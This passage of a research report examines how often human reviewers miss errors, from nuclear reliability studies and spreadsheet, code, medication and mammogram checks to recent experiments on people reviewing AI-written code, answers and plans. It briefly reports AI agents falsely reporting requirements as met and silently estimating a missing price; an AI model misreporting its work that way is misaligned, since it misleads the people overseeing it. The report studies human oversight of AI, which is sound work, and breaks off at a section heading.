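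### What a factor of ten allows

If an estimate of 0.10 is right to within a factor of ten, the true probability can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. Out of 100 flawed steps, a plan reviewer with that estimated miss rate might miss anywhere from one to all of them. The same uncertainty matters less for rare errors. If an estimate of 0.001 is ten times too low, the person still gets the task right 99% of the time.

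The factor-of-ten test is also easy to pass. The flat 0.01 that weapons analysts once used is within a factor of ten of every true value from 0.001 to 0.1. An analyst who always answered 0.10 would never be more than a factor of ten too low, because no probability exceeds 1. The 72% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a constant guess would have done on the same tasks. The correlations are better evidence of skill, since giving every task the same estimate doesn't distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

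### ASEP and the operator examinations

Swain described ASEP, his simplified version of THERP, as somewhat conservative, meaning that its human error probabilities should tend to be too high. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) checked this against the simulator examinations that licensed American operators take to requalify.

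The examination reports covered 4,071 critical tasks, of which operators failed 45, or 1.1%. Gore and colleagues had planned to sort the tasks into detailed categories and calculate a failure rate for each, but 45 failures were too few for that. Instead, they had licensing examiners apply ASEP to all the failed tasks and to a random sample of 162 from the full set.

On average, the ASEP estimates were about twice the observed failure rate. Low estimates showed little or no bias, but high ones were considerably too high. Gore and colleagues also found a positive correlation between the estimates and the true failure probabilities, significant at close to the 1% level.

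An average error of a factor of two can't be compared directly with Kirwan's results, though it looks much better, because averaging over many tasks lets estimates that are too high offset estimates that are too low. Using the weapons analysts' flat 0.01 for every task would have come even closer to the overall rate of 1.1%, but it would not have shown which tasks were difficult.

The study also covers little of what a plan reviewer does. Gore and colleagues tested only the part of ASEP that covers actions after diagnosis. They scored individual operators and left out errors that coworkers might have caught, so the results do not test HEPs for checking. The examiners who applied ASEP had spent years watching operators take these examinations, which may have made their estimates more accurate than an outsider's.

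### Fourteen crews in a simulator

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a later test, in which diagnosis was central, at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators took part, and thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at particular points. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

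In two scenarios a tube burst in a steam generator, and in two others the steam generators lost their water supply. Each kind of accident had a standard version and one with extra faults.

The hardest event resembled the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve stayed partly open, and each crew had five minutes to order a second valve closed to block the leak. For half the crews, the indicator showed that the relief valve was open, and none of them failed. For the other half, it wrongly showed that the valve was closed, and all of them failed.

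One team used ASEP to make these estimates, among others:

| Event | Crews that failed | Estimated HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the leaking valve when its indicator shows "closed" | All | 0.025 |
| Lowering reactor pressure quickly, with an extra pump fault | 2 of 14 | 0.025 |
| Lowering reactor pressure quickly, standard version | 1 of 14 | 0.004 |
| Starting emergency cooling after missing an earlier deadline, with faulty gauges | 0 of 7 | 0.312 |

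The team gave the same HEP to an event that every crew failed and to one that only two crews failed. It gave its highest HEP in the table to an event that no crew failed. A second team, which combined ASEP with THERP, estimated a 0.02 probability of failing to identify and isolate the burst steam generator when the radiation indicators were also not working. Half the crews failed to do this, which is 25 times the estimated rate.

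Both teams assumed that a crew needed no further diagnosis once it was following the emergency procedures. ASEP adds an HEP for diagnosis to an HEP for carrying out the response, so this assumption set the diagnosis HEP to zero. But the crews had to keep reassessing the situation as they worked through the procedures. The first team did include diagnosis in the scenarios with no water supply, where it identified many of the crews' actual difficulties.

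An analyst could make the same mistake with plan review by assuming that a reviewer who follows a checklist doesn't have to make any judgments. One item may be to confirm that a column is unused, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

In the harder version of the water-supply accident, crews were supposed to start emergency cooling when the water level fell below 12% in two of three steam generators. Two of the three gauges had stuck above 12%, so a crew that relied on the readings would never see the signal to act. Seven of ten crews missed the deadline. Of the three that met it, only one had recognised the faulty readings. The other two had let the reactor pressure rise too high, which was another reason to start the cooling. Similarly, a plan reviewer can reject a flawed step for a mistaken reason, and anyone who only counts rejections will wrongly conclude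 that the reviewer found the flaw.

All seven crews that missed the deadline started the cooling soon afterwards, before the simulated core was damaged. By then they had more cues to act on. Most analyst teams had expected more failures because they used THERP's dependence model. The NRC concludes that analysts should look at how the situation and the available information change, and rely less on fixed facts such as whether the same crew does both tasks.

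The analyst teams also disagreed with one another. Even excluding the highest and lowest estimates for each event, their HEPs differed by about a factor of ten in the water-supply scenarios and by up to a factor of 100 in the burst-tube scenarios. No method consistently gave the highest or lowest estimates.

The experiment had too few crews to confirm low HEPs, though it could expose severe underestimates. When none of 14 crews fails, the NRC's 90% range for the true HEP runs from 0.0001 to 0.13, so estimates of 0.001 and 0.1 both fit that result.

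Noisy estimates can produce both the underestimates at Halden and the seemingly contradictory finding by Gore and colleagues that ASEP's high estimates were too high. Gore and colleagues grouped tasks by their estimated HEP, so the tasks with the highest estimates will include many whose difficulty the analysts overrated. The Halden comparison instead ranked events by how the crews did, and the analysts will have underrated the difficulty of many of the hardest ones. The examination study also left out diagnosis, which the Halden analysts had most trouble with.

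### Analysts who use the same method

Almost every method at Halden had only one team, so the NRC could not easily separate the effect of a method from that of the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up in which at least two teams used each of four methods. Nine teams predicted how four crews would perform in an American plant's training simulator. This time, the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

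*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, which compares the two experiments, reports that the nine teams' estimates of human error probability differed by a factor of about 10 to 30 for most events. For a standard burst tube, which every team rated the easiest event, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1,000. As at Halden, the teams tended to underestimate the probability of error in the hardest events.

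Teams using ASEP agreed with each other more closely than teams using SPAR-H. ASEP was also the only method that did not appear to underestimate the hardest event, although teams using it had made some severe underestimates at Halden. Two or three teams per method are too few to show which method is better. But the difference from ASEP's results at Halden suggests that a method's accuracy depends heavily on who applies it and how.

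Teams sometimes reached similar totals for different reasons. One ASEP team attributed most of its HEP for a difficult event to carrying out the response, when the difficulty lay mainly in diagnosis. A similar analysis of plan review could attribute missed flaws to reviewers pressing the wrong button when they had misjudged the step. The HEP might be about right, but a company that relied on the analysis would redesign the button instead of helping reviewers judge the steps.

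Forester and colleagues traced the disagreements to both the methods and the analysts. Teams broke tasks down differently and estimated different completion times. They interviewed trainers in different ways and drew different conclusions from the answers. When a method had no factor for something analysts thought important, they had to represent it with another factor. Teams also differed on when to give credit for recovery, and some withheld it to be cautious.

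Some analysts went beyond a method's instructions to make up for its weak treatment of diagnosis. This may have improved their predictions, but it makes the method look better than it would if analysts had only followed the manual.

The spread between teams was smaller than in the Halden experiment. The plant visits may have helped, but some analysts had taken part in that experiment and most knew its results, so they may have learned from it.

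### Diagnosis and computer screens

A plan reviewer works at a computer and mostly does diagnosis. When Britain assessed two new reactor designs with digital controls, a review of published error data concluded that existing methods probably underestimate HEPs for both computer-based work and diagnosis.

*The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), notes that the methods in common use predate computer interfaces and that methods for identifying and quantifying errors of thinking are not yet fully developed. Until they are, it recommends relying more on evidence that designers have looked for possible errors and reduced them.

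Together, the tests suggest that ASEP may somewhat overestimate how often trained people make errors in carrying out known steps, while several methods underestimate how often people make errors in hard diagnosis. The HEPs that the latter methods give for missing a subtle flaw in a plan are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. This is an inference from studies of reactor operators, since none of the experiments involved reviewing plans.

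The tests also predate IDHEAS-ECA. Yang and Park's newer simulator study measured dependence and did not test whether any method's HEPs match observed error rates.

### The case for using the numbers

An analyst can still use inaccurate HEPs to compare review arrangements, as Swain and Guttmann intended. If the estimates for two arrangements are both ten times too low, their ratio is still correct. The analyst can also identify which step contributes most to the risk.

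The evidence partly supports this use. In the American experiment, most teams' HEPs fell as the events became easier. At Halden, the predictions as a whole correctly ranked the four hardest events in the burst-tube scenarios. But many individual teams got the order wrong, and some teams' HEPs for events that no crew failed were within a factor of ten of their HEPs for events that most crews failed. An analyst can probably trust a large difference between two estimates more than a small one.

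Halden was arguably an unusually harsh test. Its scenarios combined faults that rarely occur together, and it often defined failure more strictly than a normal risk assessment does. Some crews that counted as failures went on to bring the accident under control. This is a fair defence of the methods for ordinary plant work, but a weaker one for plan review, where a reviewer matters most when a flaw is unusual and hard to see.

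It is less certain whether the methods beat unaided guessing. Kirwan and Gore found correlations that show the estimates were better than random numbers, but neither compared the estimates with those of equally experienced people who used no method. Gore's examiners already knew a lot about which tasks operators fail, and might have ranked the tasks just as well without ASEP.

### What regulators accept

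Nuclear regulators accept HEPs as part of a wider argument for safety. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, requires analysts to work out what people do in a task, how they could fail and what would reveal the failure before estimating an HEP. Not every safety case needs numbers, and a company must still make reasonable improvements even if the estimated risk is low.

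ONR expects a second analyst to be able to arrive at a similar HEP. The nine teams in the American experiment would have struggled to meet that standard. Inspectors should look closely at any claim that the probability of human error, for one action or several combined, is below 0.00001, and be wary of generic "screening" values that a company uses to avoid analysing a task.

The guide expresses caution about time-reliability curves, which estimate the chance of failure from the time available, and notes that at least two have been invalidated. ASEP relies heavily on such a curve for diagnosis. Extra time doesn't help a plan reviewer who has no reason to doubt a step, though a time-reliability curve would imply fewer misses.

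ONR also asks companies to consider whether people rely too much on automated protection and become less dependable. For example, a reviewer might assume that the AI system or an automatic test has already caught any serious flaw.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no approved list of human reliability tools for other hazardous industries. Bell and Holroyd reviewed 35 tools for HSE and judged 17 potentially useful, including THERP, HEART and SPAR-H. They considered ASEP suitable only for nuclear plants. Their conclusions do not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

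The American regulator, the NRC, mainly demands that the method suit the question. Its *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006), a draft for public comment, gives the example of an application meant to explain why people might fail. A method that derives its HEP only from the time available would be unsuitable, because it treats time as the cause of every error. After Halden, the NRC also warned against the common assumption that some methods always give safely high values and can therefore be used as a first screen.

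ONR lets a company take an HEP from a database only if the company can justify that the context and the influences on performance are similar enough. To use THERP's 0.10 for plan review, a company would have to argue that judging an AI system's database changes is like checking a colleague's valve settings against a list. That comparison holds, at best, for flaws in plain view, such as a wrong date.

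## How often people miss errors in documents, code and medical images

THERP's miss rate of 0.10 applies to a checker who can see directly whether an item is right. Researchers have measured miss rates in several jobs that need more judgement, usually by planting errors and counting how many of them people miss. Almost all the rates are well above 0.10.

### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheet inspectors, like plan reviewers, check whether each item does what it should. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students inspect it, first alone and then in groups of three. Students working alone were overconfident, and they found 63% of the errors (a miss rate of 0.37) even though Panko had tried to keep them from rushing.

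The groups of three found 83% of the errors. When they met, they found no new errors, and one group left out an error that a member had already found. Individuals missed 37% of the errors, so if the members' misses had been independent, a group would have missed 0.37³, or 5%, rather than 17%. The members had first worked alone, so their misses probably overlapped because the same errors were hard for everyone.

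Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, asked 13 professionals and 34 students to correct a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% and the students 58%. Some people noticed an error but fixed it wrongly, so these rates overstate how many errors people missed. Most of the professionals also considered the four spelling and similar clerical errors irrelevant. Without those four, the professionals corrected about 77%, a miss rate of about 0.23.

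People who looked at more cells corrected more errors, and the number of cells they looked at accounted for about 64% of the variation between participants. So some of the missed errors were probably in cells that people never opened.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Detection rates varied widely by error. In one test of experienced developers, fewer than 60% caught the simplest of 14 errors, and fewer than 10% caught each of the three hardest.

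### Program code

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed changes before they take effect. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a Java change with two planted bugs. One bug denied some customers a discount they were due, and the other doubled the shipping cost to Britain. The reviewers didn't know that the experimenters had planted any bugs. Of the reviewers, 51% missed the discount bug and 53% missed the shipping bug.

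Reviewers missed the discount bug more often when they saw its file last (64%) than when they saw it first (39%). The difference for the shipping bug was smaller and not statistically significant. Most reviewers thought the order of the files had not affected them. If plan review works the same way, reviewers are more likely to miss a flaw near the end of a long plan.

The 54 reviewers who missed the discount bug were only slightly more likely than reviewers overall to miss the shipping bug (56% against 53%), so these misses did not come from a few careless people. But the experimenters had already excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task.

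How familiar a flaw looks can matter even more. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people code with one of two security flaws. One version inserted a user's text directly into a database query, a textbook mistake that lets an attacker alter the query. The other accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both versions failed to validate input, and reviewers could see everything they needed in the code. Of the reviewers given the textbook flaw, 35% missed it, compared with 79% of those given the other.

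Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Only 20 of the 80 found it, even though the warning should have removed the expectation of correct work that Swain and Guttmann blamed for checkers' misses. Some of the rest said they lacked the knowledge to spot it, and others mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

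Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found a similar rate with a wider range of flaws. In 24 reviews by professional developers without AI help, the median reviewer found half of the planted issues. Most of these issues made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code, and a reviewer could notice one and decide not to mention it. The researchers also avoided flaws that were too obvious, such as a bug that crashes the program. This makes the test realistic, but the miss rate partly reflects their choice of flaws.

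Some older experiments found higher miss rates. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, cites one in which individuals found 23% of the planted defects and teams of three found 44%.

### Medication

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it, but the second nurse rarely checks independently. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, double-checking did not significantly reduce medication errors when the first nurse's information influenced the second nurse. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking. Most studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent, so the evidence can't show how well independent double-checking would work.

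*Opioid Room of Horrors* reports how often individual nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors missed hazards planted in a simulation of giving an opioid. Among them, 45% missed the wrong strength or form of the drug, 45% missed a documented allergy, 40% missed a mismatch between the names on the wristband and the patient's record, and 37% missed an expired drug.

Comparing two names takes almost no judgement, so THERP's 0.10 should fit this check. The miss rate was 0.40, four times as high, probably because many participants never made the comparison. The median participant completed one of the seven items in the required double check. If people who do compare the names miss 10% of mismatches, a third of the participants didn't compare them.

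### Mammograms

Breast screening provides miss rates from real work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In the group screened without AI, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, screening detected 73.8% of the cancers (95% confidence interval 68.9% to 78.3%), with a false alarm rate of 1.5%.

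The other 26.2% were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there was no next one. Some of these cancers were not yet visible at screening, so 26.2% overstates how often radiologists missed a visible cancer. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. They sorted the mammograms into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs, and those on which the original readers had missed a cancer. If half of the interval cancers in the trial were invisible at screening, the trial's radiologists missed about 15% of all visible cancers.

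However, the 26.2% also leaves out some misses. A slow-growing cancer that radiologists overlook doesn't count as an interval cancer if the next screening finds it. The trial's figures imply that radiologists detected about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of visible cancers. The radiologists without AI therefore probably missed at least 1.4 of every 6.4 cancers that radiologists could detect with AI support, or about 22%.

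A single reader misses more cancers on mammograms than two readers do. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first reader detected 63.7% of cancers, and two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements detected 73.9%. The second reading therefore caught 28% of the cancers that the first reader missed. Under THERP's rule for a second checker, the figure would be 50%, though no reader could have caught the cancers that were not yet visible.

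### When errors are rare

In the Swedish trial, fewer than seven in every 1,000 women had a cancer that was found either during screening without AI or in the follow-up. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this effect in visual search, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

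False alarms usually become less common when targets are rarer. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 10%, the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, and the hit rate minus the false alarm rate fell from 58 to 40 percentage points. This pattern suggests that people wanted stronger evidence before they said "yes", and had not become worse at telling targets from other things.

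A simple model shows how large the effect of such a shift can be. Suppose a reviewer scores each step by how suspicious it looks. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for sound steps and 2.56 for flawed ones. A reviewer who rejects every step that scores above 1.28 has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 10% each. Raising the threshold to 2.08 increases the miss rate to 32% and reduces the false alarm rate to 2%, although each step gets the same score as before.

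If only 1% of steps are flawed, the higher threshold for flagging a step reduces the reviewer's total errors from 10% of steps to about 2%, so it makes sense when flaws are rare. The exception is when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it can when a step deletes data.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one shifted substantially, but their ability to distinguish targets did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average. The shift was also larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Plan reviewers seldom get such immediate feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them.

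A second explanation is that people stop searching too soon when they rarely find anything. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* lists both explanations as possible causes, and they can operate together. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a third explanation, that attention drifts. Asking a reviewer to be more suspicious might correct a high threshold but would not necessarily stop the reviewer's mind from wandering.

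Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites experiments that found this in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, although they note that early laboratory studies of radiologists gave mixed results.

The spreadsheet and code experiments may therefore understate how often people miss rare flaws. Panko's spreadsheet had eight errors and, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), only about 20 unique formulas. Someone reviewing plans in which one step in a hundred is flawed has much less reason to expect a flaw. But the prevalence experiments mostly involve searching images, so they can't show how much higher the miss rate would be for plans.

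### Which errors people miss most

Omissions are especially hard to detect. Panko points out that if a spreadsheet's developer forgets one of a company's ten important costs, there is no faulty cell or blank row to reveal the mistake. Omissions are also common, making up 31% and 53% of all errors in two experiments by Panko and colleagues on how people build spreadsheets.

An omission is easier to notice if the surrounding material reveals the gap. The shipping bug in *First Come First Served* was a command missing after one country, though it appeared after other countries in the same list. Reviewers missed this bug about as often as the discount bug, which was a wrong condition. The code that Braz and colleagues used was missing a limit, but had no such pattern to reveal the gap, and far more reviewers missed it.

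Omissions are even harder to catch when a reviewer checks a plan one step at a time. If an AI system's plan deletes a table without first backing it up, every step may be correct as written, so the reviewer can judge each one accurately and still approve a dangerous plan.

Logic errors are often harder to find than slips. In proofreading studies that Panko summarises, people caught 81% of simple spelling errors but only 66% of more complex ones. But people who understand the logic well can also miss a slip. One of Bishop and McDaid's planted errors was a spending limit of 7,000 that should have been 70,000, as a note on the spreadsheet made clear. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula at a glance and didn't look closely at the number. A plan reviewer who knows databases well could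 miss a wrong year in the same way.

### Measured miss rates and THERP's 0.10

None of these studies found an overall miss rate as low as 0.10 for people working alone. Most of the rates fall towards the upper end of THERP's bounds of 0.05 to 0.5.

| Check | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 0.10 (estimate) | THERP, 1980 draft |
| Proofreading, simple and complex spelling errors | 0.19 and 0.34 | Panko |
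| Spreadsheet, professionals | 0.28 (includes failed corrections) | Bishop and McDaid |
| Spreadsheet, students alone | 0.37 | Panko |
| Spreadsheet, students in groups of three | 0.17 | Panko |
| Code, two ordinary bugs | 0.51 and 0.53 | *First Come First Served* |
| Code, textbook security flaw | 0.35 | Braz and colleagues |
| Code, missing limit on a number | 0.79 | Braz and colleagues |
| Medication, four planted hazards | 0.37 to 0.45 | *Opioid Room of Horrors* |
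| Mammograms, first reader | 0.36 (includes invisible cancers) | *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* |
| Mammograms, two readers | 0.26 (includes invisible cancers) | Gommers and colleagues |

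## How often people miss errors in AI output

In the studies of spreadsheets, code and medication, people checked other people's work. AI output could be harder to check because it usually reads well and comes with an explanation, which may reassure reviewers, or easier because reviewers know that AI systems make mistakes. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026 that used AI output with known errors, people missed about half of the errors or more.

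### Code written by AI

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Each programmer judged ten AI-written assertions, half of them wrong, and spent about two minutes on each. They accepted 51% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

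These two rates show that the programmers had little information for telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. In the model of suspicion scores used earlier to explain the effect of rare targets, the average scores of sound and flawed items were 2.56 standard deviations apart. Here the gap would be only about 0.6. With a gap that small, a reviewer would have to reject about 75% of the correct assertions to cut the miss rate to 10%, so asking reviewers to be more suspicious would not help much.

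Participants rarely caught some errors. For a function that returns the elements two lists share, 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% rejected a wrong one that failed when the first list contained duplicates. Experience and skill in Python did not predict accuracy.

Skill mattered when people supervised an AI agent that wrote whole functions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They left 43 of 71 silent defects (61%) unresolved in the code they handed over, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had noticed the defect but failed to fix it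 in four cases, so they failed to notice about 55% of the silent defects.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The rate varied even more by defect, with participants resolving 75% in one task and 8% in another.

Few of the misses came from people who did no extra checking, since participants went beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases. A log of their activity would therefore have made nearly all of the reviews look diligent. In 23 cases, however, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One billing function ignored refunds, and a participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero. Participants produced evidence of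 the defect in 35 cases but misread it in five of them.

### Answers and plans from AI agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that browses the web to answer questions. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished runs that used GPT-5, half of which had ended in a wrong answer. They had a soft limit of five minutes per run and could look things up themselves. The published averages imply that, when shown the agent's usual display of its steps, the participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers (46%) and rejected 2 of 24 right ones (8%).

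In an earlier round of the same research, participants asked the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people questioned a chatbot about difficult two-choice problems in law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. Each person got four problems, spent about seven minutes on each, and knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was wrong on one of the four. Participants reached the correct answer to that problem in 72 of 192 cases, a miss rate of 62.5%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

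Participants' overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they also rejected about 18% of the chatbot's correct answers. They would have done better by accepting every answer, since the chatbot was right 75% of the time. The model dates from 2023, so the result is better evidence about reviewers than about current chatbots.

Only one of these experiments had people judge plans before the AI carried them out. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) showed 248 online workers step-by-step plans that GPT-3.5 had written for everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the six plans were flawed. The 127 workers who could not edit the plans expressed trust in 87% of their judgements of flawed plans, the same rate as for sound plans.

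The 87% probably overstates how often the workers made a harmful mistake, because the AI carried out one of the flawed plans correctly about three-quarters of the time. The clearest case of a harmful mistake involved a plan that put two currency trades into one step. The system could perform only one action per step, and the plan failed every time, but about 84% of the workers trusted it. They had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but a person who forgot it would have seen nothing wrong with the plan.

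| Study | Reviewers | Material | Share flawed | Time per item | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | Assertions | 1/2 | About 2 minutes taken | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Functions | 1/3 silent, 1/3 visible | About 6 to 11 minutes taken | 0.61 for silent defects (includes failed fixes) | Not reported |
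| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology workers | Answers with a record of steps | 1/2 | 5-minute soft limit | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 online participants | Chatbot answers | 1/4 | About 7 minutes taken | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | 127 online workers | Whole plans | 1/2 | About 5 minutes planned | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Flaws would be much rarer in plans from a good AI system than in these experiments, so the prevalence effect could raise miss rates at work. But mistakes in an experiment have no real consequences, and one of Dissanayake's participants admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

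### How much of this is automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite available evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A plan reviewer makes a commission error by approving a step that deletes the wrong table, and an omission error by not asking for a backup the plan leaves out.

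A reviewer who misses a flaw in AI output might have missed the same flaw in a colleague's work, so a high miss rate does not prove automation bias. The 51% miss rate in Kaufman and Murali's experiment is close to the rates for the two ordinary bugs in *First Come First Served*, where reviewers were not judging AI output. The tasks were too different for a proper comparison, but the similarity suggests that many of the misses could have occurred because the flaws were hard to see.

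Medicine has better evidence of the bias itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% and 20% correctly. Some of that gap may exist because the right suggestions helped. A study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, avoids this problem by comparing accuracy with a baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

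Other results are more favourable to reviewers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment were indistinguishable from those by doctors without one. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot. But the trial had no planted errors, so it can't show how often they would have caught a wrong assessment.

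According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. About one-eighth of the original figure remained, which is close to THERP's 0.10. Reviewing a dictated note is much closer to the direct comparison THERP assumes than judging a database change is, because the clinician who dictated the note knows what it should say.

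Many studies of AI drafts don't measure how often reviewers miss errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly assess AI-drafted replies to patients by message length and by how much clinicians edit them. Clinicians edited nearly all the drafts in live use, but this doesn't show that they caught the errors, because a clinician can rewrite a greeting and still miss a wrong dose.

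### Explanations and confidence

Kaufman and Murali preregistered their prediction that explanations would help. Some assertions had a plain-English comment that matched the code exactly, some had a comment that was too strict, incomplete or wrong, and some had no comment. Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they matched the code.

Incomplete comments may have been worse than no comments. Participants judged 54% of assertions correctly with an incomplete comment and 63% with no comment, though that difference may be due to chance. Accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Participants' confidence was higher with an incomplete comment (4.25 out of 5) than with no comment (3.99). An AI system's summary of a plan step is often incomplete in the same way, because it gives the step's purpose but leaves out what else the step will change.

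How an agent's work is presented may affect how often people catch its errors more than whether the agent explains itself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing an agent's run with 12 participants. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

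In the experiment with the 46% miss rate, the researchers then built the checklist into the full record of steps and compared this version with the ordinary display. The miss rate stayed at 11 out of 24. False alarms fell from two to none, and people who found errors took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But the average confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7.

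A likely reason is that the checklist put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported it had met, even if the report was false. These ticks worked much like a display of the AI's confidence, and one participant complained that the system seemed completely sure of itself. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a true difference of 20 percentage points in the miss rate. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a clearer display is enough.

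Looking for outside evidence can also raise trust in wrong answers. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in an AI system's answers, including the incorrect ones, after researching them online.

### Warnings and feedback

In Dissanayake's experiment, half of the flawed code visibly failed its checks, which showed participants that the agent could be wrong. Overall, this made almost no difference to how many silent defects they resolved: 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after.

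The order of tasks may have hidden a brief effect. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a single correct plan could be enough to undo the caution that a visible failure produced.

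Showing participants their own mistakes looks more promising. After three tasks, they saw which of their solutions had worked, and the miss rate for silent defects then fell from 72% to 49%. They did not check more often in the second half, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Their average confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results had suggested that the questions contained a trap.

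Some of Recchia's participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning, but they did not do detectably better than the others.

### AI critics and debate

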